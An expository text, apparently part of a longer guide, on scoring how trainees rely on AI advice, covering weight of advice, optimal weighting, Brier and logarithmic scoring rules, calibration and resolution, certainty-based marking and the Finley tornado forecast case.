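The losses become even less stable when the evidence can add little to the baseline. With the 95%-accurate assistant, even perfect choices would get only 97 cases right, so the unit is at most 2 cases. D, who gets about 92 right, would have a total loss of at least 2.7. An instructor could avoid this by reporting losses as numbers of decisions, which are also easier to understand. In the original example, E lost about seven correct decisions through caution and one through poor choices.

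Estimating the benchmark is the hardest part. Real exercise cases aren't sorted by one cue, and each may have its own map and reports. If the instructor treats every case as unique, each kind of evidence appears with only one outcome, and the "ideal" decision-maker memorises the correct answers. In the example, this overfitting would raise the benchmark from 88 to 92 and D's discrimination loss from 0.30 to 0.50. It would also bring back the outcome standard, because the benchmark would penalise trainees for errors that nobody could have foreseen.

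Guo and colleagues use the overfitted figure as an upper bound and in their main analyses. For a lower bound, they use an algorithm to group similar cases, estimate the payoffs from part of the data and check them on the rest. More groups capture more of the evidence, but too many cause overfitting again. A course could more simply choose a few cues before the exercise and use earlier trainees' results to estimate how often the AI is right with each.

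An instructor who has such an estimate can also look for cues that trainees neglect. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) measures how much an ideal decision-maker would gain by adding a cue to a person's existing decisions. In the example, adding the cue to A's decisions would give an ideal decision-maker eight more correct decisions. Real trainees may gain less because people can misread AI advice or give it too much or too little weight, as *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out.

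The benchmark can also understate the best possible score, because the ideal decision-maker can only choose between the trainee's first answer and the AI's. She can't correct the eight errors they share. Correcting five of them would take D to 90, above the supposed maximum of 88. Guo and colleagues note a similar limit for numerical estimates, where a person can settle on a figure that is neither their own first answer nor the AI's.

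## Weight of advice for numerical estimates

When the answer is a number, a trainee doesn't have to choose between accepting the advice and overriding it. Suppose a trainee counts 40 vehicles in a photograph of an assembly area, the AI reports 60, and she settles on 55. Weight of advice expresses how far she moved as a share of the distance between her first estimate and the advice:

- Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

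If a trainee first estimates 40, sees the AI's estimate of 60 and then answers 55, her weight of advice is (55 − 40)/(60 − 40), or 0.75. It would be 0 if she had kept her own estimate, 1 if she had adopted the AI's, and 0.5 if she had settled halfway between them. The formula needs a first estimate, so it works only with the sequential protocol, in which trainees answer once before seeing the advice and again afterward.

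### From human advisers to algorithms

Psychologists developed the measure to study how people use each other's advice. Harvey and Fischer (1997) trained people to different levels on a judgement task, then stopped giving feedback and offered advice instead. People took more advice from advisers with more experience than they had, but even experienced people took some from novices. *Taking advice* also reports that experienced people took about twice as much advice on the most important judgements, apparently to share responsibility for them. A staff officer might move toward an AI's figure to share the blame for a mistake, and his weight of advice would be the same as if he had found the figure convincing.

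Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people gave advice less weight than their own opinion, and that advisers lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, then asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events and showed them answers from earlier students. They gave this advice an average weight of only 0.27, although the advisers were about as accurate as they were. Even so, their average error fell from 56 years to 45. Later papers often cite Bonaccio and Dalal's 2006 review of this research for the finding that people give advice too little weight.

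*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) applied the measure to advice from algorithms. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight. The average weight of advice was 0.45 among people who believed the estimate came from an algorithm and 0.30 among those who believed it came from other people.

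Logg and colleagues also tested 70 US national security professionals, the closest group here to a military staff. They and 301 lay people guessed the same man's weight and forecast three events, such as whether the United Kingdom would formally begin to leave the European Union by July 2017. The professionals gave little weight to any advice, and their forecasts were less accurate than the lay people's when the advice came from an algorithm.

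Recent work on AI advice uses the same fraction. In 2025, Bo and colleagues tried three cut-offs on it for deciding when a jar estimate counted as accepting GPT-4o's advice. Campagner and colleagues' 2026 paper includes a version of the formula among existing measures of reliance, though their own medical studies scored diagnoses.

### Influence without a right answer

The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so the trainee who moved from 40 to 55 has a weight of 0.75 however many vehicles the photograph showed. She cut her error from 20 to 5 if it showed 60, but raised it from 2 to 13 if it showed 42.

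For one question in Logg and colleagues' study, participants estimated the probability that a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of 2016. The advice was 12%, and the event took place. Anyone who started at 40% and adopted the advice got a weight of 1, even though their forecast became less accurate.

Weight of advice therefore measures influence and isn't a score. A high weight can't establish over-reliance, because the advice may have been right.

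The same is true of the route cases if the two routes are coded as 0 and 1. In a disagreement, the weight is then 1 when the trainee accepts the advice and 0 when they override it. The average weight over the 34 disagreements is the reliance level from Guo and colleagues' framework. Blanket trust therefore gets the highest value, and C, who guesses, scores higher than E, who shows judgement.

### Where the fraction breaks down

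If the trainee's first estimate equals the advice, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. Dropping these cases loses information, because advice can affect people without changing their estimates. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* reports that advice that agrees with a person's first opinion can make overconfidence worse. A trainee may become surer of a wrong count because the AI gave the same number, and the weight of advice can't measure that effect.

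The weight is also unstable when the trainee's first estimate is close to the AI's. Suppose a trainee estimates that a photograph shows 58 vehicles, the AI estimates 60, and she looks again and changes her answer to 55. Her weight is −1.5, although she changed her estimate by only three vehicles. If her weight in nine other cases was 0.75, this one case lowers her average to 0.53.

Logg and colleagues change weights below 0 to 0 and weights above 1 to 1, which would make this trainee's average 0.68. A better remedy is to make cases with a larger distance to the advice count for more. The instructor multiplies each movement by the distance in that case, adds up the results, and divides the total by the sum of the squared distances. If the distance was 20 vehicles in each of the nine other cases, this gives 0.75, and the close case has little effect on the result.

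Values outside the range from 0 to 1 can be meaningful. A trainee who counted 40 vehicles and saw the AI's estimate of 60 might look again, notice a column under the trees that she and the AI had both missed, and settle on 70. Her weight is 1.5, and cutting it to 1 would hide that she corrected an error she shared with the AI. Such cases may be rare, since the final estimate lay between the first estimate and the advice in over 95% of Yaniv's cases.

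The version that Campagner and colleagues list ignores whether a trainee moved toward the AI's estimate or away from it. A trainee who went from 40 to 30 after seeing the AI's estimate of 60 would get a weight of 0.5, the same as one who went from 40 to 50.

A trainee's average weight can mislead even when each weight is sound. An average of 0.5 could come from a trainee who always moves halfway to the AI's figure, or from one who adopts that figure half the time and ignores it otherwise. Soll and Larrick (2009) found that people tend to either choose one of the two estimates or average them. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, put the shares in Soll and Larrick's four experiments at close to 50% for choosing and about 20% for averaging. In Yaniv's first study, 58% of the weights were 0.3 or lower, 22% were 0.7 or higher, and the remaining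 20% were in between.

A trainee who always splits the difference with the AI can be much more accurate than one who picks between the two figures at random, even though both give the advice an average weight of 0.5. Suppose the trainee's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 20 vehicles, the AI's is 10, and their errors are unrelated. Splitting the difference gives a typical error of 11.2, while picking at random gives 15.8. An instructor should therefore look at the spread of the weights as well as their average.

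### The best fixed weight

To judge whether a weight is too high or too low, an instructor needs to know what it should have been. Call the weight w, the trainee's typical error σ_h and the AI's σ_a. The final estimate is (1 − w) times the first estimate plus w times the advice, so its error combines the two errors in the same proportions. If neither source tends to count too high or too low, and their errors are independent, then

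- Expected squared error = (1 − w)²σ_h² + w²σ_a²

This is lowest where its slope is zero, which means where (1 − w)σ_h² = wσ_a². Solving for w gives

- Best fixed weight = σ_h² / (σ_h² + σ_a²)

With typical errors of 20 for the trainee and 10 for the AI, the best fixed weight on the advice is 400/500, or 0.8. It reduces the expected squared error from 400 to 80 and the typical error from 20 to 8.9, which is lower than the AI's 10. Bednarik and Schultze derive the same formula by finding the value most likely to be true given both estimates. An equal split is best only when the two sources are equally accurate, so a trainee who gives expert advice a weight of 0.5 still gives it too little, as *Context of advice* points out.

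Another experiment by Logg and colleagues shows why the benchmark matters. Some people received advice from one randomly chosen person, and others from an algorithm that used the estimates of 314 people. On average, people gave the algorithm's advice more weight, 0.34 against 0.24. But Logg and colleagues set the best weight at 0.5 for one person's advice and 1 for the algorithm's, so people fell further short with the algorithm. Their benchmark of 1 is close to the formula's result, which is 314/315 for the average of 314 people who are equally accurate and make independent errors.

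The assumption of independent errors is the one most likely to fail in staff work, because trainee and AI may count from the same photograph and miss the same vehicles. If the correlation between their errors were 0.5, with typical errors still 20 for the trainee and 10 for the AI, the best fixed weight on the AI's count would rise from 0.8 to 1, which means simply copying the AI. Bednarik and Schultze also leave out systematic bias, so a trainee who knows that the AI counts decoys as vehicles could do better than the formula allows.

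Accuracy changes little when the weight is near its best value. In the example, weights of 0.7 and 0.9 both give a typical error of 9.2, while 0.8 gives 8.9. Bednarik and Schultze also consider people who misjudge their accuracy relative to their adviser's. By their formula, a trainee who overrates her relative accuracy threefold would use a weight of 0.57 and have a typical error of 10.3.

Yaniv found something similar in real answers. Using the correct dates, he calculated that the best weight averaged 0.44, compared with the students' actual average of 0.27. Adding 0.17 to every weight would have reduced their errors by only 3% to 6%, and that reduction could be due to chance. A small departure from the best weight is therefore a poor reason to mark a trainee down.

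### Two ways to turn it into a score

One possible score is the average weight on good advice minus the average weight on bad advice. In the route cases, this difference is Youden's J. For numerical estimates, the instructor must first decide which advice counts as good.

In Yaniv's third study, 76 people dated 24 events, and a computer generated advice by moving each person's own answer 15 to 75 years earlier or later. Averaged over the groups in the study, the weight of advice was about 0.34 when the advice pointed toward the correct date and 0.28 when it pointed away, so people had only a little ability to tell the two apart.

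Advice can be in the right direction from a person's first estimate but further from the truth. In Yaniv's sample question, the person dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905 and the adviser says 1830. The canal opened in 1869, so the best weight on the advice was 0.48, and adopting it fully would have increased the error from 36 years to 39. Sorting advice by how reliable it looked beforehand avoids this problem and avoids blaming trainees for errors they could not have foreseen.

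The other possible score compares the improvement in a trainee's estimates with the improvement from the best fixed weight:

- Share of possible improvement = (squared error of first estimates − squared error of final estimates) / (squared error of first estimates − squared error at the best fixed weight)

All squared errors are averages over the cases. To compare the two scores, suppose that a visible cue, such as cloud in the photograph, shows when the AI's count is less reliable. The AI's typical error is 5 in the four-fifths of cases with clear skies and 20 in the rest, or 10 overall. The trainee's is 20 in both kinds of case. The table turns the five trainees' acceptance rates for right and wrong advice into weights on reliable and unreliable advice, except that C adopts or ignores each figure at random. The last three rows show other policies for comparison.

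| Trainee or policy | Weight on reliable advice | Weight on unreliable advice | Gap | Typical error | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (accepts everything) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 10.0 | 0.94 |
| B (accepts nothing) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 20.0 | 0.00 |
| C (accepts half, at random) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 15.8 | 0.47 |
| D (accepts often, with judgement) | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 8.6 | 1.02 |
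| E (accepts seldom, with judgement) | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 12.4 | 0.77 |
| Always 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 8.9 | 1.00 |
| Best weight for each kind of advice | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 7.7 | 1.07 |
| All or nothing, by the cue | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 0.94 |

A trainee who gives the AI's advice the same weight in every case, whether 0, 0.8 or 1, has a gap of zero, so the gap gives no credit for blanket trust or blanket distrust. But a larger gap isn't always better. A trainee who adopts every reliable figure and ignores every unreliable one has the largest possible gap, yet her estimates are no more accurate than A's. In cloudy cases the AI is still as accurate as she is, so she should average its estimate with her own instead of ignoring it.

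A trainee can score a high share of the possible improvement by giving the advice the same weight in every case. Copying every AI figure gives a share of 0.94, which is higher than E's share from real judgement, and a trainee who learned the formula could reach 1.00 by applying a weight of 0.8 throughout. Only a share above 1 suggests that the trainee adjusted the weight to the evidence, and even the best weights reach only 1.07. D's average squared error is only 8% below that of the constant weight, a small difference given that luck alone can easily change such an average by 30% in a 20-case exercise. The share also depends on the first estimates, so a trainee could inflate the apparent improvement by deliberately making a bad first estimate.

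The two weights in each row are more useful for feedback than either score. D's weights of 0.82 and 0.25 are both below the best values of 0.94 and 0.50. The larger shortfall is on unreliable advice, which she should discount less. E responds to the cue but should move much further toward the AI's figure in both kinds of case. To give this feedback, an instructor has to use earlier exercises with known answers to estimate the typical errors of the trainee and the AI under each condition.

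## Stated probabilities that the advice is right, marked with proper scoring rules

A trainee's weight of advice shows how far she moved toward the AI's figure, but not how reliable she thought it was. An instructor can ask her how likely the AI is to be right in this case. If she answers 70%, one case can't show whether that estimate is right, because the AI should be wrong in about three out of ten such cases even if she judges perfectly. To mark the answer, the instructor needs a rule that gives the trainee the best expected score when she reports what she believes.

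Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, noted that a weather forecaster who knows the marking system may predict whatever scores best instead of what he expects to happen. Brier called this "hedging" or "playing the system", and proposed a score for probability forecasts that would remove the temptation.

### Why squaring the error rewards honesty

Let p be the stated probability that the AI is right, and let x be 1 if it turns out to be right and 0 if it turns out to be wrong. The score for one case is the squared error, and the Brier score is the average over all cases:

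- Brier score = average of (p − x)²

Lower is better. A perfect set of answers scores 0, and total confidence in the wrong outcome every time scores 1. (Brier added up the squared errors for rain and for no rain, which doubles every value, so his scale runs from 0 to 2.)

Suppose a trainee really believes the AI has a chance b of being right, and reports p. With probability b she loses (1 − p)², and otherwise she loses p². Her expected loss is

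- b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = b − 2bp + p² = (p − b)² + b(1 − b)

Her report affects only the first term, which is zero when p = b and positive otherwise, so she does best by reporting her real belief. Overstating or understating it by ten percentage points worsens her score by 0.1², or 0.01, on average.

If the penalty is the distance between a trainee's stated probability p and the outcome x (1 if the advice is right, 0 if it is wrong), she can do better by exaggerating. When she believes the advice has probability b of being right, her expected penalty is b(1 − p) + (1 − b)p, which equals b + p(1 − 2b). If b is above 0.5, this falls as p rises, so she should always say 100%. For example, a trainee who believes the AI is 70% likely to be right expects to lose 0.42 by saying 70% and only 0.30 by saying 100%.

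*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if no other report has a better expected score than reporting one's real belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. The Brier score is strictly proper, but the linear penalty is not proper. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the theory from McCarthy's 1956 account of which rules are proper to Savage's 1971 work, which used such rules as a foundation for the idea of probability as personal belief.

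The other well-known strictly proper rule is the logarithmic score, which depends on the probability the trainee gave to what actually happened:

- Logarithmic score = average of −ln(p) when the AI is right and −ln(1 − p) when it is wrong

The logarithmic score also has its lowest expected loss when p = b, because the slope of that loss, −b/p + (1 − b)/(1 − p), is zero only there. It differs from the Brier score mainly at the extremes. A trainee who says 100% and is wrong gets an infinite penalty, so one such answer would ruin her score for the whole exercise. An instructor who uses this score has to bar answers of 0% and 100%. The Brier score's penalties are always finite and it is easier to explain, so it is the better choice for most courses.

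### The 34 disagreements

In the worked example, the assistant is right in 19 of the 20 disagreements where the visible cue is favourable and in 3 of the other 14, or 65% overall. A trainee who uses the cue might put the probability that the advice is right at 95% in the first group and 20% in the second.

| Stated probability that the AI is right | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Linear penalty |
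|---|---|---|---|
| always 100% | 0.353 | infinite | 0.353 |
| always 0% | 0.647 | infinite | 0.647 |
| always 50% | 0.250 | 0.69 | 0.500 |
| always 65% | 0.228 | 0.65 | 0.456 |
| 95% or 20%, by the cue | 0.097 | 0.33 | 0.191 |
| 100% or 0%, by the cue | 0.118 | infinite | 0.118 |

The trainees in the last two rows read the cue in the same way, but the second reports certainty. This exaggeration improves the linear penalty from 0.191 to 0.118 but worsens the Brier score, which is a proper rule, from 0.097 to 0.118.

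If a trainee says only 0% or 100%, her Brier score is the share of cases she gets wrong. If accepting counted as 100% and overriding as 0%, A and E would tie again at 0.353. The method can distinguish them only if trainees state probabilities between 0% and 100%.

The fourth row is more troubling because a trainee who says 65% every time, without reading any cases, scores much better than one who always trusts or always distrusts the advice. The rule is working as intended. Brier pointed out that the best constant forecast is the base rate, the overall frequency of the event, and wanted forecasters with no other skill to report it. But this trainee shows no discrimination between right and wrong advice, so a good Brier score alone can't establish that a trainee has any.

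The trainee needs to know how often the assistant is right when she disagrees with it. If she knew only that it is right in 80% of all cases, and gave that figure in every disagreement, she would score 0.252, slightly worse than the 0.25 she would get by always saying 50%.

### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into parts that separate these two kinds of knowledge. The instructor groups the cases by the probability the trainee stated and works out how often the AI was right in each group. Then

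- Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and how often the AI was right when the trainee stated it. If the AI is right in 80% of the cases where a trainee says 80%, those cases add no calibration error. Resolution is the average squared gap between how often the AI was right in each group of cases given the same probability and how often it was right overall. It is high when the trainee has separated the cases where the AI does well from those where it does badly. Uncertainty is the share of cases where the AI was right times the share where it was wrong. It is 0.228 here and depends only on the cases.

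For a single figure, the instructor can compare the Brier score with what the base rate alone would have earned:

- Skill score = 1 − Brier score / uncertainty

The table adds D, whose ratings of the advice on a four-point scale appeared earlier. D's probabilities are based on the assumption that "surely right" means a 95% chance that the advice is right, "probably right" 70%, "probably wrong" 30% and "surely wrong" 5%.

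| Stated probability | Calibration error | Resolution | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 100% | 0.125 | 0.000 | −0.55 |
| always 0% | 0.419 | 0.000 | −1.83 |
| always 65% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| D's four ratings | 0.012 | 0.078 | 0.29 |
| 95% or 20%, by the cue | 0.000 | 0.131 | 0.57 |

Resolution passes both tests from the first section. It is zero for trainees who state the same probability in every case, and it rises as trainees better separate right advice from wrong. The skill score for trainees who never vary their probability is zero or negative, depending on the one they chose, so it is a poor way to compare blanket trust with blanket distrust.

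Resolution doesn't depend on whether a trainee's probabilities run in the right direction. A trainee who misread the cue, saying 5% where it was favourable and 80% where it was not, would have the same resolution of 0.131, but her calibration error would be 0.618 and her skill score −2.13. An instructor therefore has to look at both resolution and calibration error.

The two parts are also useful as feedback. Most of D's calibration error comes from the eight cases where she gave the assistant a 5% chance of being right. It was right in two of them, so 25% would have been a better answer. Brier found a similar fault in 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only half the time. Such errors are probably easier to correct than poor resolution, because the trainee only has to attach different numbers to distinctions she already makes.

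Resolution is unreliable if the trainee uses many different probabilities. If she gave 34 different answers, each group would contain one case and resolution would reach its maximum of 0.228, whatever she knew. Even with ten, a trainee who picked them at random could expect a resolution of about 0.06, nearly half of what the cue gives. Limiting the choice to four or five probabilities reduces this problem. Using more cases also helps, because each one then affects the scores less. If the assistant had been wrong in one more of the 20 favourable cases, the cue user's skill score would have dropped from 0.57 to 0.48.

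### How a skill score can reward hedging

Murphy also warned that a skill score can give people a reason to misreport their probabilities even when it is based on a proper score. This can happen because the skill score is divided by the uncertainty, which depends on the correct answers to the same cases.

Suppose an exercise has seven disagreements. A trainee is certain about six, in which the AI is right five times and wrong once, and thinks the AI is 70% likely to be right in the seventh. If the AI is right in the seventh, the uncertainty will be 6/7 × 1/7, or 0.12. If it is wrong, the uncertainty will be 5/7 × 2/7, or 0.20. The same squared error therefore counts against her more if the AI is right, so her best report is 80%, even though she believes 70%.

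The advantage shrinks as the number of cases grows. In the full example, with the AI right in 21 of the other 33 disagreements, her best report would be 71%, so she would gain little by misreporting. An instructor can remove the advantage by dividing by a constant fixed in advance, such as the uncertainty from an earlier class. Ranking trainees against each other can also discourage honest reporting, even with the plain Brier score.

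### Which probability to ask for

The instructor could ask for the chance that the AI is right, that the trainee's own answer is right, or that the AI's answer is the better of the two. These questions are equivalent when there are only two possible answers and the trainee and the AI disagree, so a trainee who gives the AI's answer a 70% chance must give her own 30%.

With three possible routes, the AI's answer can be more likely wrong than right and still be the trainee's best choice. She might give the AI's route a 40% chance of being right, her own 35% and the third 25%. A low probability for the AI's answer is a reason to override it only if she has a better one. Asking her which of the two answers is better addresses the decision directly, but the instructor can mark her reply only when exactly one of them is right. Asking for the probability that each is right is safer, and the instructor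 can mark both probabilities against the answer key.

In the main experiments of *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people each saw language models' answers to 40 questions, with varying explanations, and stated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers measured discrimination between correct and incorrect answers by the area under the curve, where 0.5 is chance. With the models' ordinary explanations, people averaged about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal confidence, which participants couldn't see, scored 0.75 to 0.78.

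Poor judgement may be only part of the explanation, because the text gave people few cues. When the researchers selected cases where the model's wording (such as "I am not sure") matched its internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling the two apart. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, are old, so the figures may not hold for a current assistant.

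Steyvers and colleagues paid participants a flat fee and did not use a proper scoring rule. Alongside the area under the curve, they reported expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Grading trainees on that gap alone would be a serious mistake, because a trainee who said 65% in all 34 disagreements would have almost no gap without having distinguished right advice from wrong.

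In other studies, people estimate how accurate the AI is in general. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people stated after each case how likely the AI was to answer the next one correctly. They worked on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures, where a scripted AI was right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time. They moved their estimates in the right direction after each success or failure, but only about half as far as the evidence justified. They also carried expectations over between tasks. People whose estimates were ten points higher at the end of one task started the next with estimates three or four points higher, though the AI's accuracy in that task was quite different.

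Asking a trainee how likely the AI is to be right on the next case tests whether she has learned its track record. Since she hasn't seen the case yet, the best she can do is give the AI's overall accuracy, such as 65%, every time. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) went further and paid people to guess how many questions each of two AI agents would get right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* collected estimates of positive predictive value, the share of an AI's positive findings that are right, before and after the advice. Such questions suit the start and end of a course, but they can't show whether a trainee noticed that a particular answer was bad.

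The instructor can also ask about the event itself instead of whether the AI is right. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a yes-or-no task with AI recommendations, participants gave two beliefs about each of 160 photographs of faces. A staff trainee could likewise state, before and after seeing the assistant's advice, the chance that the enemy will take the northern route. If the advice is "north", her second answer is also her estimate of the chance that the assistant is right, and the difference between her answers shows how much the advice moved her.

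Stated probabilities can also be scored when the trainee and the assistant agree, so the score includes the eight errors they share. If she says 88% every time they agree, which is how often agreed answers are right, she gets a penalty of 0.77 for each shared error. If something about those eight cases bothered her and she said 50%, each penalty would be 0.25, even if she kept the wrong answer. RAIR, RSR and d′ don't measure that doubt.

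But if the score includes cases where the assistant agreed with the trainee, it also reflects her skill with maps. Over all 100 cases, a trainee who said 88% when the assistant agreed with her and 65% when it didn't would have a skill score of 0.08 without examining the advice. The instructor should therefore report scores for agreements and disagreements separately.

### From a probability to a decision

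A trainee can state good probabilities and still make bad decisions. The threshold for accepting advice is 50% when both errors are equally bad, and 80% when accepting wrong advice is four times as bad as overriding right advice. As with the area under the curve, a trainee could earn the best Brier score in the table and still accept the assistant's answer all 34 times. She would have contradicted her own probabilities in 14 cases and made eight fewer correct decisions than if she had followed them. The instructor can count such contradictions directly.

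The reverse also happens. A timid trainee says 60% when the cue is favourable and 40% when it isn't. With equal losses she makes the same decisions as the ideal decision-maker and gets 88 cases right, but her skill score is only 0.20 because she is far less confident than she should be. Calibration matters most when the two errors carry different losses. With the unequal losses, her 60% falls short of the 80% threshold, so she would override everything, including the 19 pieces of correct advice in the favourable group.

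Experiments show a loose link between beliefs and decisions. In the study by Biswas and colleagues, people who thought the AI more accurate were more likely to let it answer for them. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants stated their probability that the model was right and then chose an answer, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, the model was right 39% of the time, and both were wrong 28% of the time. The participants had some sense of which model answers were weak, since the model did worse on these questions than on the rest, but their own answers were no better.

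### Do people report what they believe?

The proof that honest reporting is the best strategy assumes that trainees understand the rule and care only about their expected score. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this on undergraduates with a task that needed almost no judgement. A computer picked a red or a blue urn, and participants knew the chance that it was red, such as eight in ten. They only had to report that chance.

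Their chance of winning the $8 reward was 1 minus their squared error. Economists call this the binarized scoring rule. Paying in chances of a prize instead of money keeps the rule proper for people who dislike risk. When the true chance was 80%, someone who reported 80% won 84% of the time, and someone who reported 70% won 83% of the time. Reporting 70% therefore lowered the chance of winning by only one percentage point, which is the 0.01 from the proof.

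Participants who saw these figures gave a wrong number 41.5% of the time. The rate was 21.7% in another group, who saw no figures but were told that honest reporting gave them the best chance of winning. In the first group, when the true chance was not 50%, more than half of the wrong reports lay between the truth and 50%. Some participants explained that they stayed at 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn came up.

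A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning lowered the rate of wrong reports somewhat, to 32.5%. A fourth group saw the winning chances only as feedback after each round, and its rate of wrong reports rose from 21.7% at the start to 34.2% by the last two rounds. An instructor who returns a Brier score after every case may therefore be teaching trainees to hedge. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), a review of the wider evidence by the same researchers, concludes that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage honest reports.

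How much hedging lowers a trainee's score depends on how she hedges. If she uses the cue but says 85% and 30% instead of 95% and 20%, her skill score falls only from 0.57 to 0.54. Her resolution doesn't change, because she still puts the same cases in the same groups. A trainee who says 50% every time, to be safe, loses all her resolution and looks as if she had noticed nothing. Even a small shift can matter if someone acts on the number. For example, a trainee who believes 85% but reports 75% falls below the 80% threshold.

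The obvious remedy is to tell trainees that honesty gives the best expected score and leave out the arithmetic. That may be hard to defend when the mark counts toward a grade, since people are entitled to know how an instructor marks them. It is also only a partial remedy, because about one report in five was still wrong in the group that saw no figures. The logarithmic score gives a stronger incentive to report honestly near 0% and 100%. Under the Brier score, understating a probability by ten points lowers the expected score by 0.01 everywhere, but under the logarithmic score the loss is about three times as large at 99% as at 80%. It is unclear whether real trainees would respond to that difference.

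Stating numbers also takes time and effort that staff under pressure may not have. Direct measurements of that effort are hard to find, but people do seem to limit it. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the 7,200 answers from their earlier experiment and found that 67.3% of the reported beliefs did not change after feedback. People who did change their number moved it almost as far as the evidence justified. The finding that people update at half the proper rate therefore combines many answers that did not change with fewer that changed by about the right amount.

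The researchers caution that an unchanged number may reflect rounding, fatigue or a wish to get on with the task, as well as an unchanged belief. An instructor who sees the same 70% ten times in a row would also struggle to tell which explanation applies. Asking for a number only when the trainee and the AI disagree, or in a few random cases, would reduce the burden.

### Three levels of certainty

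Medical schools have used a simpler version for decades. In certainty-based marking, also called confidence-based marking, students answer each question and choose one of three levels of certainty. *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (Gardner-Medwin, 2006) describes its use in 17 medical exams at University College London, each with 250 to 300 true-or-false questions and more than 300 students.

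| Level of certainty | Mark if right | Mark if wrong | Best choice when the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | below 67% |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 67% to 80% |
| 3 | 3 | −6 | above 80% |

The thresholds follow from the expected marks, which are q at level 1, 4q − 2 at level 2 and 9q − 6 at level 3, where q is the chance of being right. Level 1 is best when q is below 2/3, level 2 when q is between 2/3 and 4/5, and level 3 when q is above 4/5. Gardner-Medwin calls the scheme proper, and it is, because students get the best expected mark by choosing the level that matches their real belief. It isn't strictly proper, since a student who is 81% sure and one who is 99% sure both do best at level 3.

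A three-level scheme partly answers the objection from the urn experiment, because students don't have to state a percentage and the table of marks is short enough to learn. But they could still hedge by choosing a lower level than they should, and Danz and colleagues did not test such a scheme.

For a reliance exercise, the trainee would make her final decision and then say how certain she was of it. The decision and the confidence would go into one mark, so someone who knew which answers to doubt but accepted them anyway would lose by it. In the 34 disagreements, if each trainee chose the best level for accepting and the best level for overriding, the marks would be:

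| Trainee | Marks from accepting | Marks from overriding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (accepts everything) | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| B (accepts nothing) | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| C (accepts half, at random) | 11 | 6 | 17 |
| D (accepts often, with judgement) | 36 | 10 | 46 |
| E (accepts seldom, with judgement) | 27 | 11 | 38 |
| Ideal decision-maker, by the cue | 51 | 16 | 67 |

A and E no longer tie. The advice E accepts is nearly always right, so E can claim level 3 when accepting and admit to guessing elsewhere. A has to admit to guessing throughout, and would score −6 by claiming level 3 every time. The scheme still fails the second test, because trusting all the advice earns more than distrusting all of it, and both score above zero. Subtracting 22, the best mark available without reading the cases, would leave only D, E and the ideal decision-maker above zero.

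*Confidence Based Marking*, by the scheme's inventor, Gardner-Medwin, claims that the scheme measures knowledge more reliably than counting correct answers and encourages careful thinking. It also says that students took to the scheme readily but few teachers adopted it. Those students were judging their own knowledge over hundreds of questions, whereas a staff trainee has to judge someone else's answer, perhaps in only seven disagreements. One mistake at confidence level 3 would cancel the marks from two successes at that level.

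## Which scores blanket trust or distrust can beat

Weather forecasters discovered in 1884 that a good score can go to someone who ignores the evidence. That spring John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast, for 18 districts of the United States, whether tornadoes would occur in the coming hours. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, gives the results:

| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
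| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. G. K. Gilbert pointed out that saying "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. Yet Finley's forecasts were informative, because a tornado followed 28% of his warnings, while tornadoes occurred in under 2% of all cases.

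The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a better measure that November. He imagined a forecaster who knows the answer in a share i of the cases and guesses in the rest, saying "yes" to a share r of those. Then

- Hit rate = i + (1 − i)r
- False-alarm rate = (1 − i)r

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves i, so Peirce's measure is Youden's J under an older name. Finley gets 28/51 − 72/2,752, or 0.52, and a forecaster who always says "no tornado" gets 0. By Peirce's reasoning, D's J of 0.57 is what a trainee would get by knowing whether the advice was right in 57% of the disagreements and guessing in the others.

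### Equal marks for every blanket policy

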